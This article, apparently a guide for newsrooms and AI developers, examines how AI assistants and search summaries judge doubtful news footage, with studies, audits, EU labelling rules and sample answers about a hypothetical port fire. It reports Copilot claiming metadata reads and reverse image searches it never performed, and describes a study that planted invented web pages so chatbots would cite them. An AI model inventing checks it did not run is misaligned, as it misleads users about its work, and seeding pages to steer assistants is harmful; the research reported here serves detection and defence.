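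Repeating published fact-checks is a strength of AI assistants, but it doesn't help in the hardest cases, when nobody has checked a clip yet. Fact-checkers can also unintentionally prevent assistants from reading their work. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

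### How the errors arise

A reverse image search turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and looks for matching ones. Most chatbots in the Tow Center's test instead generated a text description of the picture and searched for that, but many pictures can fit the same description. One version of ChatGPT mistook a photograph of a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one from the war in Ukraine because both photographs showed a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true image search, which may be why it did best.

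A single misleading clue can also lead a chatbot to several wrong answers. Grok correctly placed a photograph of a flood in Valencia in Europe, but then identified the city as Venice, Italy, based on a man's "Venice Beach" T-shirt. CJR reports that chatbots that got the location wrong tended to get the date and photographer wrong as well.

AI assistants sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from accurate news. When users asked Grok about an AI-made video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it pointed to accurate reports by CBS News, CNN and Newsweek, but they were about the strikes, not the video. Forgers usually pick events already in the news, so such reports will exist whether or not a clip is genuine, and they are very weak evidence that it is.

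A failed search can also lead an assistant to call a real image fake. GPT-5 judged a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza to be AI-generated because it had not found the picture at any news agency and thought such a striking scene would have been published. The photograph had been published. GPT-5's argument would be fair if it could search the agencies' archives reliably, but it could not.

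Chatbots also describe checks that never took place. Asked about a photograph of the earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read the file's metadata, run three reverse image searches and analysed the shadows. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot with no such metadata. This is worse than a wrong answer alone, because careful readers look for a list of methods. Kim and colleagues found that their models cited visual clues that fit the verdict, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, so most gave users nothing to check.

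Chatbots can answer the same question differently because they usually generate text with some randomness and because search results change by the minute. Answers can also depend on the exact file. In the Tow Center's test, a chatbot sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. The portrait study ran its test six times with different labelled examples at the start, and about one answer in four changed at least once. Answers also vary between assistants. Grok and Perplexity gave directly opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

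Grok's answer about a video can also depend on the language of the question. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) describes an AI-made video of missiles falling like rain. When asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it placed the video in Gaza. After the missile strike on the Iranian school in February 2026, Grok told users that genuine footage came from a 2014 school attack in Pakistan. Factnameh chose these examples because Grok got them wrong, so they don't show how often it makes such errors.

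Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Factnameh that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. Someone who asks "how many ships did the missiles hit in the port?", for example, has already told the assistant that there were missiles. The news study by Suzgun and colleagues offers some support for his claim. When they added a false detail to their questions, chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

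### What investigators use them for

Trained investigators find assistants useful, mainly for suggesting where a picture was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, described in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. A version of ChatGPT came first, but Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the other models. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). The work goes faster, but investigators still have to check the results.

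The same version of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high, called six of the Tow Center's ten real photographs AI-generated. It could be the best in its class at guessing a location and the worst at judging authenticity because these are different tasks. A reporter can easily check a guessed location against a map, and lose only a few minutes if it is wrong, but a guess about authenticity usually gives them nothing to check.

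Assistants are particularly helpful with new clips, when reverse image search finds no earlier copy. Foeke Postma, a Bellingcat researcher, told CJR that assistants sometimes pick out vegetation, building styles or signs that he might not have recognised at once. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read an out-of-focus sign in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which gave them the exact location. They are less reliable at reading text when a clip is blurred or the question is leading. Grok told some users that the airport video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

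They can also catch fakes that detection software misses. All ten conventional detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* missed the same 94 AI images, and Gemini caught 45 of them. The models' knowledge of the world probably helps. When shown a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 responded that the real sign had survived the wildfire. But flagging every picture that either kind of tool identifies as fake is a poor way to combine them. Adding a conventional detector to a general-purpose model this way raised balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 pairings, because the false alarms added up too.

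The questions people ask Grok may be useful to a newsroom even when the answers aren't. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* describes a public dashboard of the posts that people most often ask Grok to fact-check. A sudden rise in questions about the port video would be one more sign that it had reached the tipping point.

Mahadevan advises against asking an assistant "Is this real?" because the question leads it to guess beyond what is in the picture. He suggests narrow requests, such as asking it to list the visible signs and landmarks or to say which details are too blurred to identify. For the port video, a reporter could ask which ports have cranes and a breakwater in that arrangement, then check the suggestions against satellite images.

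## Can an answer from an AI assistant or search engine spread a fake?

Unlike a newspaper that covers a fake, an AI assistant answering a private question usually doesn't bring it to people who had never heard of it. Someone who asks about the port video has normally just watched it, so withholding an answer does little to limit the video's spread. The assistant can still do harm by telling that person that a fake is real or that a genuine video is fake.

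The tipping-point formula gives the same result. For a private answer about a particular clip, the share of readers who have already seen the clip (*s*) is close to 1, so almost any accurate correction passes. A wrong verdict makes the benefit (*g*) negative, so it fails however few people read it.

A private answer can amplify a fake if the user didn't ask about it. Suppose someone asks "What is happening at the port tonight?" and the assistant mentions a fake video. That person might never have seen it otherwise, and thousands of others may be asking the same question. Some products even show AI-written text to people who haven't asked anything.

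| Where the AI's text appears | Who sees it | Have they usually seen the clip? |
|---|---|---|
| Private answer about the clip | The person who asked | Yes |
| Private answer about the news in general | The person who asked | Often not |
| Public reply under a post | The person who asked and others reading the thread | Mostly |
| Summary of an image search | The person who searched | Yes |
| Summary above ordinary search results | Anyone who searches for the topic | Some have |
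| Summary of trending news | Anyone who opens the page | Often not |
| Phone notification | Everyone who has alerts switched on | Often not |

### Public replies on X

Grok's replies on X are public, but few people see most of them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between users and Grok from March 7 to May 28, 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread, so most people who saw Grok's answer had probably also seen the post it was about.

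The median doesn't show how widely the few most-viewed replies spread. The fake airport video from June 2025 had 6.8 million views and 312 replies from Grok. At 44 views each, those replies would have had about 13,700 views in total, or 0.2% of the video's views. The true figure is probably higher, because more people read the replies under a popular post. Users can also share screenshots of Grok's verdict, and those views don't count towards the original reply.

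The exchanges were about 69,157 different posts, and contributors had written a Community Note on only 4.9% of them. X displays a note only if raters find it helpful, and fewer than one in five of these notes met that requirement. Notes were more common on posts that users had asked Grok to verify, where 10% had a note and 2.2% had one that X displayed. Most people who asked Grok to check a post therefore had no note to compare its answer with.

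Notes also took longer to appear, with a median of 21 hours between a post and its first displayed note, while Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request. On 86% of the posts that eventually displayed a note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. But requests for verification typically came about six hours after the post, when many people may already have seen it.

Posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a displayed note. Contributors evidently don't use those questions to decide what to check, though Bobek and colleagues suggest that they could. The sample covers only the first twelve weeks in which users could tag Grok, so habits may have changed since.

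### Search summaries

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people. Google reports more than 2 billion users, many of whom may not realise that AI wrote the text (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). Someone who searches for a video frame with Google Lens may also see an overview describing it.

For Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), fact-checkers used Google Lens to search for stills from misleading videos they had already investigated. For at least ten clips, the AI overviews failed to recognise inauthentic footage or made other false claims about it. Four overviews repeated the claim that had spread with the clip. One said a crowd was on the beach at Dover, in England, as posts about asylum seekers had claimed, though the video appears to show Goa, in India.

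Google blamed the image search rather than the summary. It said the search had found web pages and posts that paired a matching picture with false information, which the summary then used. If that is right, miscaptioned media are a particular problem, because every repost gives the search another matching page with the same false caption.

An AI overview can also wrongly attribute a fake to a trusted news organisation. After a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, an AI-made picture of a bleeding passenger circulated online. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that one overview described the picture as a still from a BBC News report. The overview linked to a real BBC article about the attack, but the article didn't include the picture. Another search for the same image produced an overview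 attributing it to a television drama.

Newsrooms sometimes supply the false information themselves. GhanaFact traced three false claims in an AI overview to an article on the news site Modern Ghana that illustrated a helicopter crash with a recycled, unlabeled image. A human reader might guess that the image was only an illustration, but the overview presented it as a picture of the crash.

Overviews for ordinary searches look better, at least for text. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026, and an overview appeared for 13.7% of them and for 65% of those that were questions. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other results on the first page. Of the 98,020 factual claims in the overviews, 11% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1%, and the text the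 researchers could retrieve didn't mention the other 7%.

These figures are less reassuring for footage. The credibility scores covered only 60% of the cited pages, and many of the unscored pages were on social media, where unverified clips usually appear. The researchers also excluded social media posts when they checked the claims, because they couldn't collect the text reliably.

### A false alert from a true headline

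In December 2024, some iPhone users received a false notification under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The claim came from an Apple feature that used AI to shorten the BBC's news alerts. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month and got no response until January 2025, when Apple promised an update to make the AI's role clearer. After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

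The feature could turn an accurate story into a falsehood. Willison (2024) notes that the feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". The same kind of error could remove the doubt from a careful headline, shortening "No confirmation yet of port fire in anonymous video" to "Port fire". That summary would reach many people who had never seen the video or asked about it.

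### Data voids

A data void is a search query for which little reliable material exists, so unreliable material fills the results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) explains how manipulators exploit these gaps. A search engine can only rank pages that exist, so if the only pages about a burning port come from people promoting the video, one of those pages will rank first.

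Breaking news is a common cause of data voids. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, recount one of Golebiewski and boyd's examples, the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. False claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information did, and people who searched for the town's name found them. Voids can also form around terms that manipulators invent, old terms that reliable writers no longer use, and loaded questions that those writers rarely address.

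On an ordinary results page, a careful reader may notice that every link leads to an unfamiliar blog or forum. An AI summary can turn the same links into a confidently worded paragraph, which makes the lack of reliable sources harder to notice.

To test how easily an AI answer can spread a fake, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions containing the claims, in neutral, excited and sceptical wording. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Pages about claims attached to breaking news were the most likely to appear. Pages never appeared if the researchers had done nothing to help search engines find them.

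Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 included some warning or expression of doubt. The other 109, or 22% of all the answers, drew on an invented source without any warning. Asking a sceptical question instead of a neutral one raised the share of the 149 that carried a warning from 16% to 41%, but it didn't significantly reduce how often the page appeared. The test subjects were deliberately chosen to have no competing coverage, so 22% is not an error rate for ordinary news questions.

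### What happened to Google's warnings

Google introduced three notices for searches with poor results. In 2020, it began telling users when nothing matched their search well. In 2021, it added a notice that begins "It looks like these results are changing quickly". Google explained that the first information published about breaking news may not be the most reliable, and suggested checking back later. In 2022, it added a warning that the results might not be reliable.

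For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for the notices in 1.4 million searches, run in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The notice about fast-changing results appeared for only two searches in each of the first two rounds and ten in the third. These counts don't show how often it appears in the first hour of a story, because the researchers searched for phrases people had already shared on social media. The reliability notice appeared for 301 searches in the first round and none in the third.

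The results had barely improved in the meantime. Using a model trained on searches that had received the reliability notice, Robertson and colleagues estimated that there were 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as notices. In *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, Williams (2025) writes that Google never announced a change. Google's help page, *Reliable results on Search*, still describes a message with the words "aren't many great results".

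We don't know whether search engines' warnings reach AI assistants that use search results. A 2025 audit of chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, notes how little is known about this and recommends that search engines pass the warnings on. The standing note under Google Lens overviews, "AI responses may include mistakes", is a poor substitute because it is the same whether the overview draws on ten good sources or one anonymous post.

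Google says it withholds its AI overviews on topics that are sensitive or "rapidly evolving". Xu and colleagues found some support for this, since only 7.5% of political searches produced an overview. But overviews appeared for 32% of trending searches on the day of the Artemis II moon launch, well above the average. A scheduled launch has plenty of reliable coverage, so this doesn't necessarily break Google's policy. The Huntingdon overviews are harder to excuse because they described fake pictures of an attack that was only days old.

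Ticong (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google also updated its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. The update may deter some people from planting fakes, but it won't help much when the people reposting the port video believe it.

### Silence gives an assistant nothing to cite

Suppose a regional newsroom determines that the port video is fake when it has only 200 views, and publishes nothing because the video hasn't reached the tipping point. Someone then asks an assistant whether the port is burning. The assistant's search returns the anonymous post and a few accounts repeating it, but not the newsroom's conclusion, because the newsroom hasn't put it anywhere the assistant could find it.

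How much a single correction would help depends on why assistants repeat falsehoods. One accurate page could be enough if no reliable source has covered the subject, but it may make little difference if the web is full of propaganda about it.

The evidence on Russian propaganda favours the second explanation, though not decisively. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that figure for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In the paper's own test of four chatbots, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim. The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions about details with little or no mainstream coverage. But the test used only 13 questions, and Lawfare describes cases where AI systems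 picked up a false story because it had spread through so many fringe outlets. The promoters of an hour-old port video have rarely had time to spread it that widely.

Assistants have often replaced wrong answers with right ones once a correction was online. DFRLab saw this with the airport video's Community Note, and Full Fact saw it in its retests. Neither compared these results with results for similar fakes that nobody had corrected, so some answers might have improved anyway. Answers that cite the correction are good evidence that it helped.

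Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use it. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search improved the models' verdicts only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised their scores by 233% on average. The models are now old, and they could have copied PolitiFact's verdicts from the summaries. Still, the gap suggests that finding the right article was a large part of the problem.

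An AI assistant sometimes answers without searching the web. Hours after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told Wired that the capture had not happened. Two days later, it searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the error to the automated systems that decide which questions need a search. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that claims about it probably came from misinformation. More news coverage would not have prevented either error.

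### Publishing without promoting

Newsrooms still have strong reasons not to publish a prominent article about a clip with 200 views, especially since few of those viewers will ask an assistant about it.

But a newsroom can publish a correction without promoting it, by putting a short page where search engines can find it and keeping it off the home page, social media and phone alerts. Suppose 300 people read the correction, either on the page or in an assistant's answer, and 270 of them had already seen the video. Then *s* is 0.9, and the page does more good than harm unless the harm to each new reader is more than nine times the benefit to each person corrected.

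Another outlet could pick up a page like this, or an assistant could mention the fake to someone who had only asked for news about the port. If the fake accuses a private person of something, the page could also tie their name to the accusation in search results for years. In those cases, and for sexual deepfakes, publishing nothing will often be better.

The page could also be so low-profile that assistants never find it. In the test by Guerra and colleagues, visibility to search engines had a stronger effect than any other factor they varied. That probably gives an established newsroom an advantage over an anonymous account, but the researchers tested only false claims, not corrections.

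A newsroom can report that ships are loading normally, which supplies some of the missing information without mentioning the video. An assistant could use that report to answer "Is the port on fire?" The report's wording matters because similar searches can return different material. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of results. Someone who asks about an explosion might never see a story headlined "Shipping schedule unchanged".

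Nobody seems to have directly tested whether publishing a correction without promoting it improves AI assistants' answers. Fact-checkers could take fakes with small audiences, publish unpromoted corrections for a random half of them, and ask several assistants about all the fakes every day for a week. Comparing the two halves would show how much the corrections improve the answers. It would be harder to find out how many people first heard of a fake from its correction, and a newsroom needs that number to fully weigh publishing against staying silent.

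## How should an AI assistant answer when the footage is in doubt?

When footage is in doubt, an AI assistant should usually withhold a verdict on whether the clip is real, but still tell the user what it checked and what is known about the event. Someone who has just watched the port video and asks about it could get four kinds of answer:

- **A refusal:** "I can't verify videos." This avoids a wrong verdict, but the user learns nothing, and the video is still the only evidence they have.
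- **An unresolved answer:** "I can't tell whether this video is real. The cranes look right, but I have found no other footage of a fire." The user at least learns where the doubt lies.
- **A verdict with evidence:** "The video is fake. A reporter photographed the same tanks undamaged an hour later." This is the most useful answer if it is right and the most harmful if it is wrong.
- **A referral:** "The regional newspaper is checking this video and posting its findings." The page it points to can stay useful as the story changes, but in the first minutes there may be nobody to point to.

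An assistant can refer the user elsewhere while also giving a verdict or saying that the question is unresolved. Simply refusing to answer makes sense mainly when the assistant can neither open the file nor search the web, and it should then give that as the reason.

### What people do with "unsure"

About a third of American adults who get news from chatbots struggle to separate true claims from false ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). One experiment suggests that a chatbot's honest "unsure" can backfire.

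In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political news stories, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, and others were either shown fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 or could choose to see them.

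ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Among people who always saw its answers:

- Belief in the two false headlines marked "unsure" was 9 percentage points higher than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16 points.
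- Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was 13 points lower.
- The gap between belief in true and false headlines did not change significantly. Fact-checks written by people widened it by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

Two headlines are very little evidence for a conclusion about uncertainty. The wording may also have misled people, because ChatGPT's uncertain answers often contained "It is possible that", which someone skimming could easily take as mild support.

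Participants may also have read "unsure" as a hint that a headline was true, and they would have been right about 13 of the 15 headlines marked "unsure". But then belief in those 13 should have risen too, and the researchers report no significant rise.

When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who had chosen to see its answers were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who had chosen not to. The answers may not have caused this, because people may have chosen to see them mainly for headlines they already found plausible. The same could be true of people who ask an assistant about a clip.

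In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

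The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the medical study, the system gave an answer and expressed doubt about it, and the doubt made people less likely to follow the answer when it was wrong. When ChatGPT said it was "unsure," it gave no answer, so people may have relied on the headline instead. Similarly, if an assistant can't judge the port video, its user may rely on the video itself, so the assistant should supply other evidence, such as whether the fire service has reported a fire.

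### Warnings and links

Many chatbots put the same general warning under every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how warnings about risk affect people who use chatbots for health information. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbots, but people were just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on them. That confidence could be justified if the warnings helped people make better decisions.

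Links are more useful in principle, since users can check them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, but also research showing that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) adds that people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are irrelevant or made up.

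An assistant should explain what each link supports. For example, if it cites a BBC report of an attack near a port, it could add that the report doesn't mention the video the user asked about. Otherwise users may assume that the BBC has authenticated the video.

Even detailed evidence may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI answer to evidence in research papers. With this interface, the 26 participants trusted the AI less but did not rely on it significantly less. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have kept some participants from editing the AI's text much. Someone checking a video on a phone may be even more rushed, so the answer itself should include the most important evidence.

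The assistant should also express doubt early. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked Meta AI about a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A user who read only the first paragraph would have seen a false claim attributed to a respectable source and missed the caveat.

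### When to withhold a verdict

An assistant can decide whether to give a verdict by comparing expected losses. Suppose the loss is 10 for calling a fake clip real, 8 for calling a real clip fake, and 1 for withholding a verdict. If *p* is the probability that the clip is fake, the expected loss is 10*p* for answering "real" and 8(1 − *p*) for answering "fake".

If *p* is the probability that the footage is fake, answering "real" is better than withholding a verdict when 10*p* < 1, which means *p* is below 10%. Answering "fake" is better than withholding when 8(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 87.5%. Between those thresholds, the assistant should withhold a verdict because the evidence doesn't support one.

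More generally, let *A* be the harm from calling a fake clip real, *B* the harm from calling a real clip fake, and *W* the harm from withholding a verdict. The assistant should answer "real" when the probability that the clip is fake is below *W*/*A*, and "fake" when it is above 1 − *W*/*B*. The table shows what happens when one of these harms changes.

| Situation | Fake called real | Real called fake | No verdict | Answer "real" below | Answer "fake" above |
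|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | 10 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 87.5% |
| A fake could start a panic | 50 | 8 | 1 | 2% | 87.5% |
| A real clip would be evidence of a war crime | 10 | 40 | 1 | 10% | 97.5% |
| The user urgently needs an answer | 10 | 8 | 3 | 30% | 62.5% |

If the penalty for withholding a verdict is more than about 4.4, and the penalties for wrongly answering "real" and wrongly answering "fake" stay at 10 and 8, the assistant should never withhold. It should answer "real" when *p*, the probability that the footage is fake, is below 44% and "fake" when it is above.

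The rule assumes that withholding carries the same penalty whether the clip is real or fake, which may be wrong. If the 9-point rise in the headline experiment carried over to video, 9% of users would come to believe a fake because the assistant was unsure about it. The penalty for withholding would then be 0.9 higher whenever the clip was fake. The threshold for answering "fake" would fall from 87.5% to about 79%, while the threshold for "real" would rise only from 10% to 11%.

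The thresholds are useful only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Of the clips an assistant gives a 5% chance of being fake, about 5% should turn out to be fake. If 30% are fake, the average penalty for answering "real" is 3, three times the penalty for withholding.

Calibration also depends on how many of the pictures people send in are fake. If half are fake, an assistant using the starting weights for each kind of error could pass on Gemini 3.8 Flash's "fake" verdicts on circulated pictures but not its "real" ones. If only a tenth are fake, the assistant could pass on the "real" verdicts but not the "fake" ones, because a picture labeled fake has an 81% chance of being fake and one labeled real has a 4% chance of being fake. The assistant should withhold both kinds of verdict on the convincing crisis videos, where Gemini did little better than chance.

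A developer can test calibration by recording the probability the assistant gives for each clip and comparing it with what fact-checkers later establish. This test leaves out clips that nobody resolves, which are probably the hardest, so the assistant may look better calibrated than it is. The assistant shouldn't show users a percentage until it has done well in such a test.

An assistant should also apply the rule separately to the file, the caption and the event. For example, it may have enough evidence to confirm that there was a fire but not that the video is authentic.

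### Fewer refusals, more errors

NewsGuard's repeated audits show what happened when chatbots became more willing to answer. They cover false claims in the news, not specifically footage.

In the newest test, from July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it got the point right at the beginning and reached the correct conclusion.

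In NewsGuard's regular series, the latest edition is the May 2026 *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*. It tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims, but the public summary doesn't give a failure rate. Earlier summaries do:

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 28% | – | – |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
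| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions that chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% to zero. Debunkings rose by 14 percentage points and false answers by 17. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer more questions about current events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

Whether the later chatbots were an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which counts refusals and false answers equally, fell from 49% to 35%. But if a false answer counts as 10 points of harm and a refusal as 1, the total per 100 questions rose from 211 to 350. The later chatbots did better only if repeating a falsehood is less than about 1.8 times as bad as giving no answer.

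But chatbots can refuse less often without making more errors. In July 2025, they repeated falsehoods about as often as in August 2024 and refused far less. The rate of repeated falsehoods then jumped from 20% to 35% in August 2025, which suggests that results depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard chooses. NewsGuard linked June's poor results to breaking news in which reliable information arrived late, as it might with the port video.

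NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it gains customers when chatbots look unreliable. It sells ratings and data that AI companies can use as safeguards, and its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises custom testing for them. That interest doesn't make its counts wrong, but the audits contain only false claims, so they don't measure how often chatbots reject true ones.

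### What the companies ask of their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, the ways to limit the damage from errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The first draft, from May 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

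That order fits the abstention rule, but it doesn't determine whether an assistant should answer when it is 80% sure. Someone first has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train its Claude models. According to the essay *Model Integrity and Character*, the constitution's account of honesty includes having "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". This is the right aim for the port video, but it also leaves open how sure Claude should be before giving a verdict.

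These rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed, but Claude's answers included state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk propaganda than when it succeeded. In NewsGuard's tests with Sora videos, ChatGPT rarely disclosed that it couldn't identify AI-generated content.

Since late 2025, people have been able to upload a picture or short video to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. The app then looks for a SynthID watermark. If it doesn't find one, a good answer is "I found no SynthID watermark, but that doesn't show the video is real".

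A company can also withhold an AI answer before the user sees it. After NPR gave Microsoft the queries that its search engine, Bing, had answered wrongly, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. This prevents the errors from recurring, but only for questions that somebody has already reported.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who has to label what:

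- **Companies that provide AI generators** must put machine-readable marks in synthetic images, video, audio and text. Systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply.
- **Organisations and professionals who make deepfakes** must label them so that people can see or hear the label, at the latest when they first encounter the content. A hidden watermark isn't enough.
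- **Organisations and professionals who publish AI-written text** to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless the text has had human review or editorial control. Checking only the spelling doesn't count.
- **Companies that provide chatbots** must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission published its final guidelines on July 20, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

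The Act defines "deepfake" more broadly than most people do. Its definition covers realistic AI-made places, objects and events as well as people, so an AI-made video of a burning port would count. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a discreet disclosure.

The port video may still have no label under these rules. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so an anonymous person who posted it as a private individual would have no duty to label it unless they regularly earned money from such posts. The labelling rules don't cover miscaptioned media that AI hasn't altered. Content made before August 2 needs no label either, and generators don't have to mark standard edits.

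An assistant should treat a missing label as only weak evidence that footage is real. Article 50 of the EU AI Act places the labelling duties on those who provide the generators or publish the content. It doesn't require an assistant to work out whether somebody else's clip is fake.

### Three answers about the port

Suppose the anonymous account posted the port video at 6:40 p.m. on a Tuesday, and that the fire later turns out to be real. In the answers below, each source would be a link. Ten minutes after the post, a good answer might be:

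> I can't tell whether this video is real, and as of 6:50 p.m. on Tuesday, I had found no confirmation of an attack on the port. I found no earlier copy of the video and no SynthID watermark, but neither result shows that it is genuine. The cranes look like those in photographs of the port named in the caption, but I have not confirmed the date. The fire service and the port authority have not reported a fire, though it may be too early for a report. If you are near the port, I recommend moving away from any smoke and following the fire service's alerts without waiting for someone to verify the video.

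The first sentence covers both the video and the alleged attack, so a hurried reader is less likely to take doubt about one as support for the other. The answer includes safety advice because withholding a verdict could seriously harm someone downwind, and the advice is sound whether or not the video is real. The assistant must also have carried out every check it lists, since chatbots have invented such checks before.

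By three hours, it can confirm more about the event than about the video:

> There is a fire at the port, but I can't confirm that this video shows it or that anyone attacked the port. The fire service says its crews are at the fuel terminal, and it has not given a cause. The regional newspaper matched the cranes and storage tanks to the port, but has not established when the video was filmed. Nobody has reached the person who posted the video, and it could still be altered or AI-made. The newspaper is checking it and posting updates. I last checked at 9:40 p.m. on Tuesday.

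The fire service's statement makes the event close to certain, but it says nothing about this particular video.

After two days, the video itself may be settled:

> The video is genuine and shows a fire at the port on Tuesday evening. The caption gives the right place and date, but nobody has established its claim that the fire was an attack. The newspaper examined the original video file and matched the flames to a ferry passenger's recording. The port authority blames a fuel leak, and independent investigators have not published their findings. I last checked at 6:40 p.m. on Thursday.

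Answering only "The video is real" would be accurate but could easily lead the user to believe there had been an attack. If the newspaper instead found that the video was fake, the answer should open with "The video is fake, but there was a fire at the port on Tuesday".

Each answer includes the time it was given because an assistant usually can't withdraw an answer later. A newspaper can correct an article at the same web address, but a screenshot of an assistant's first answer might still circulate when "I can't tell" is no longer true.

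Some features of these answers have experimental support, though the experiments used written questions and claims rather than footage. Others are inferences from how newsrooms work:

| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
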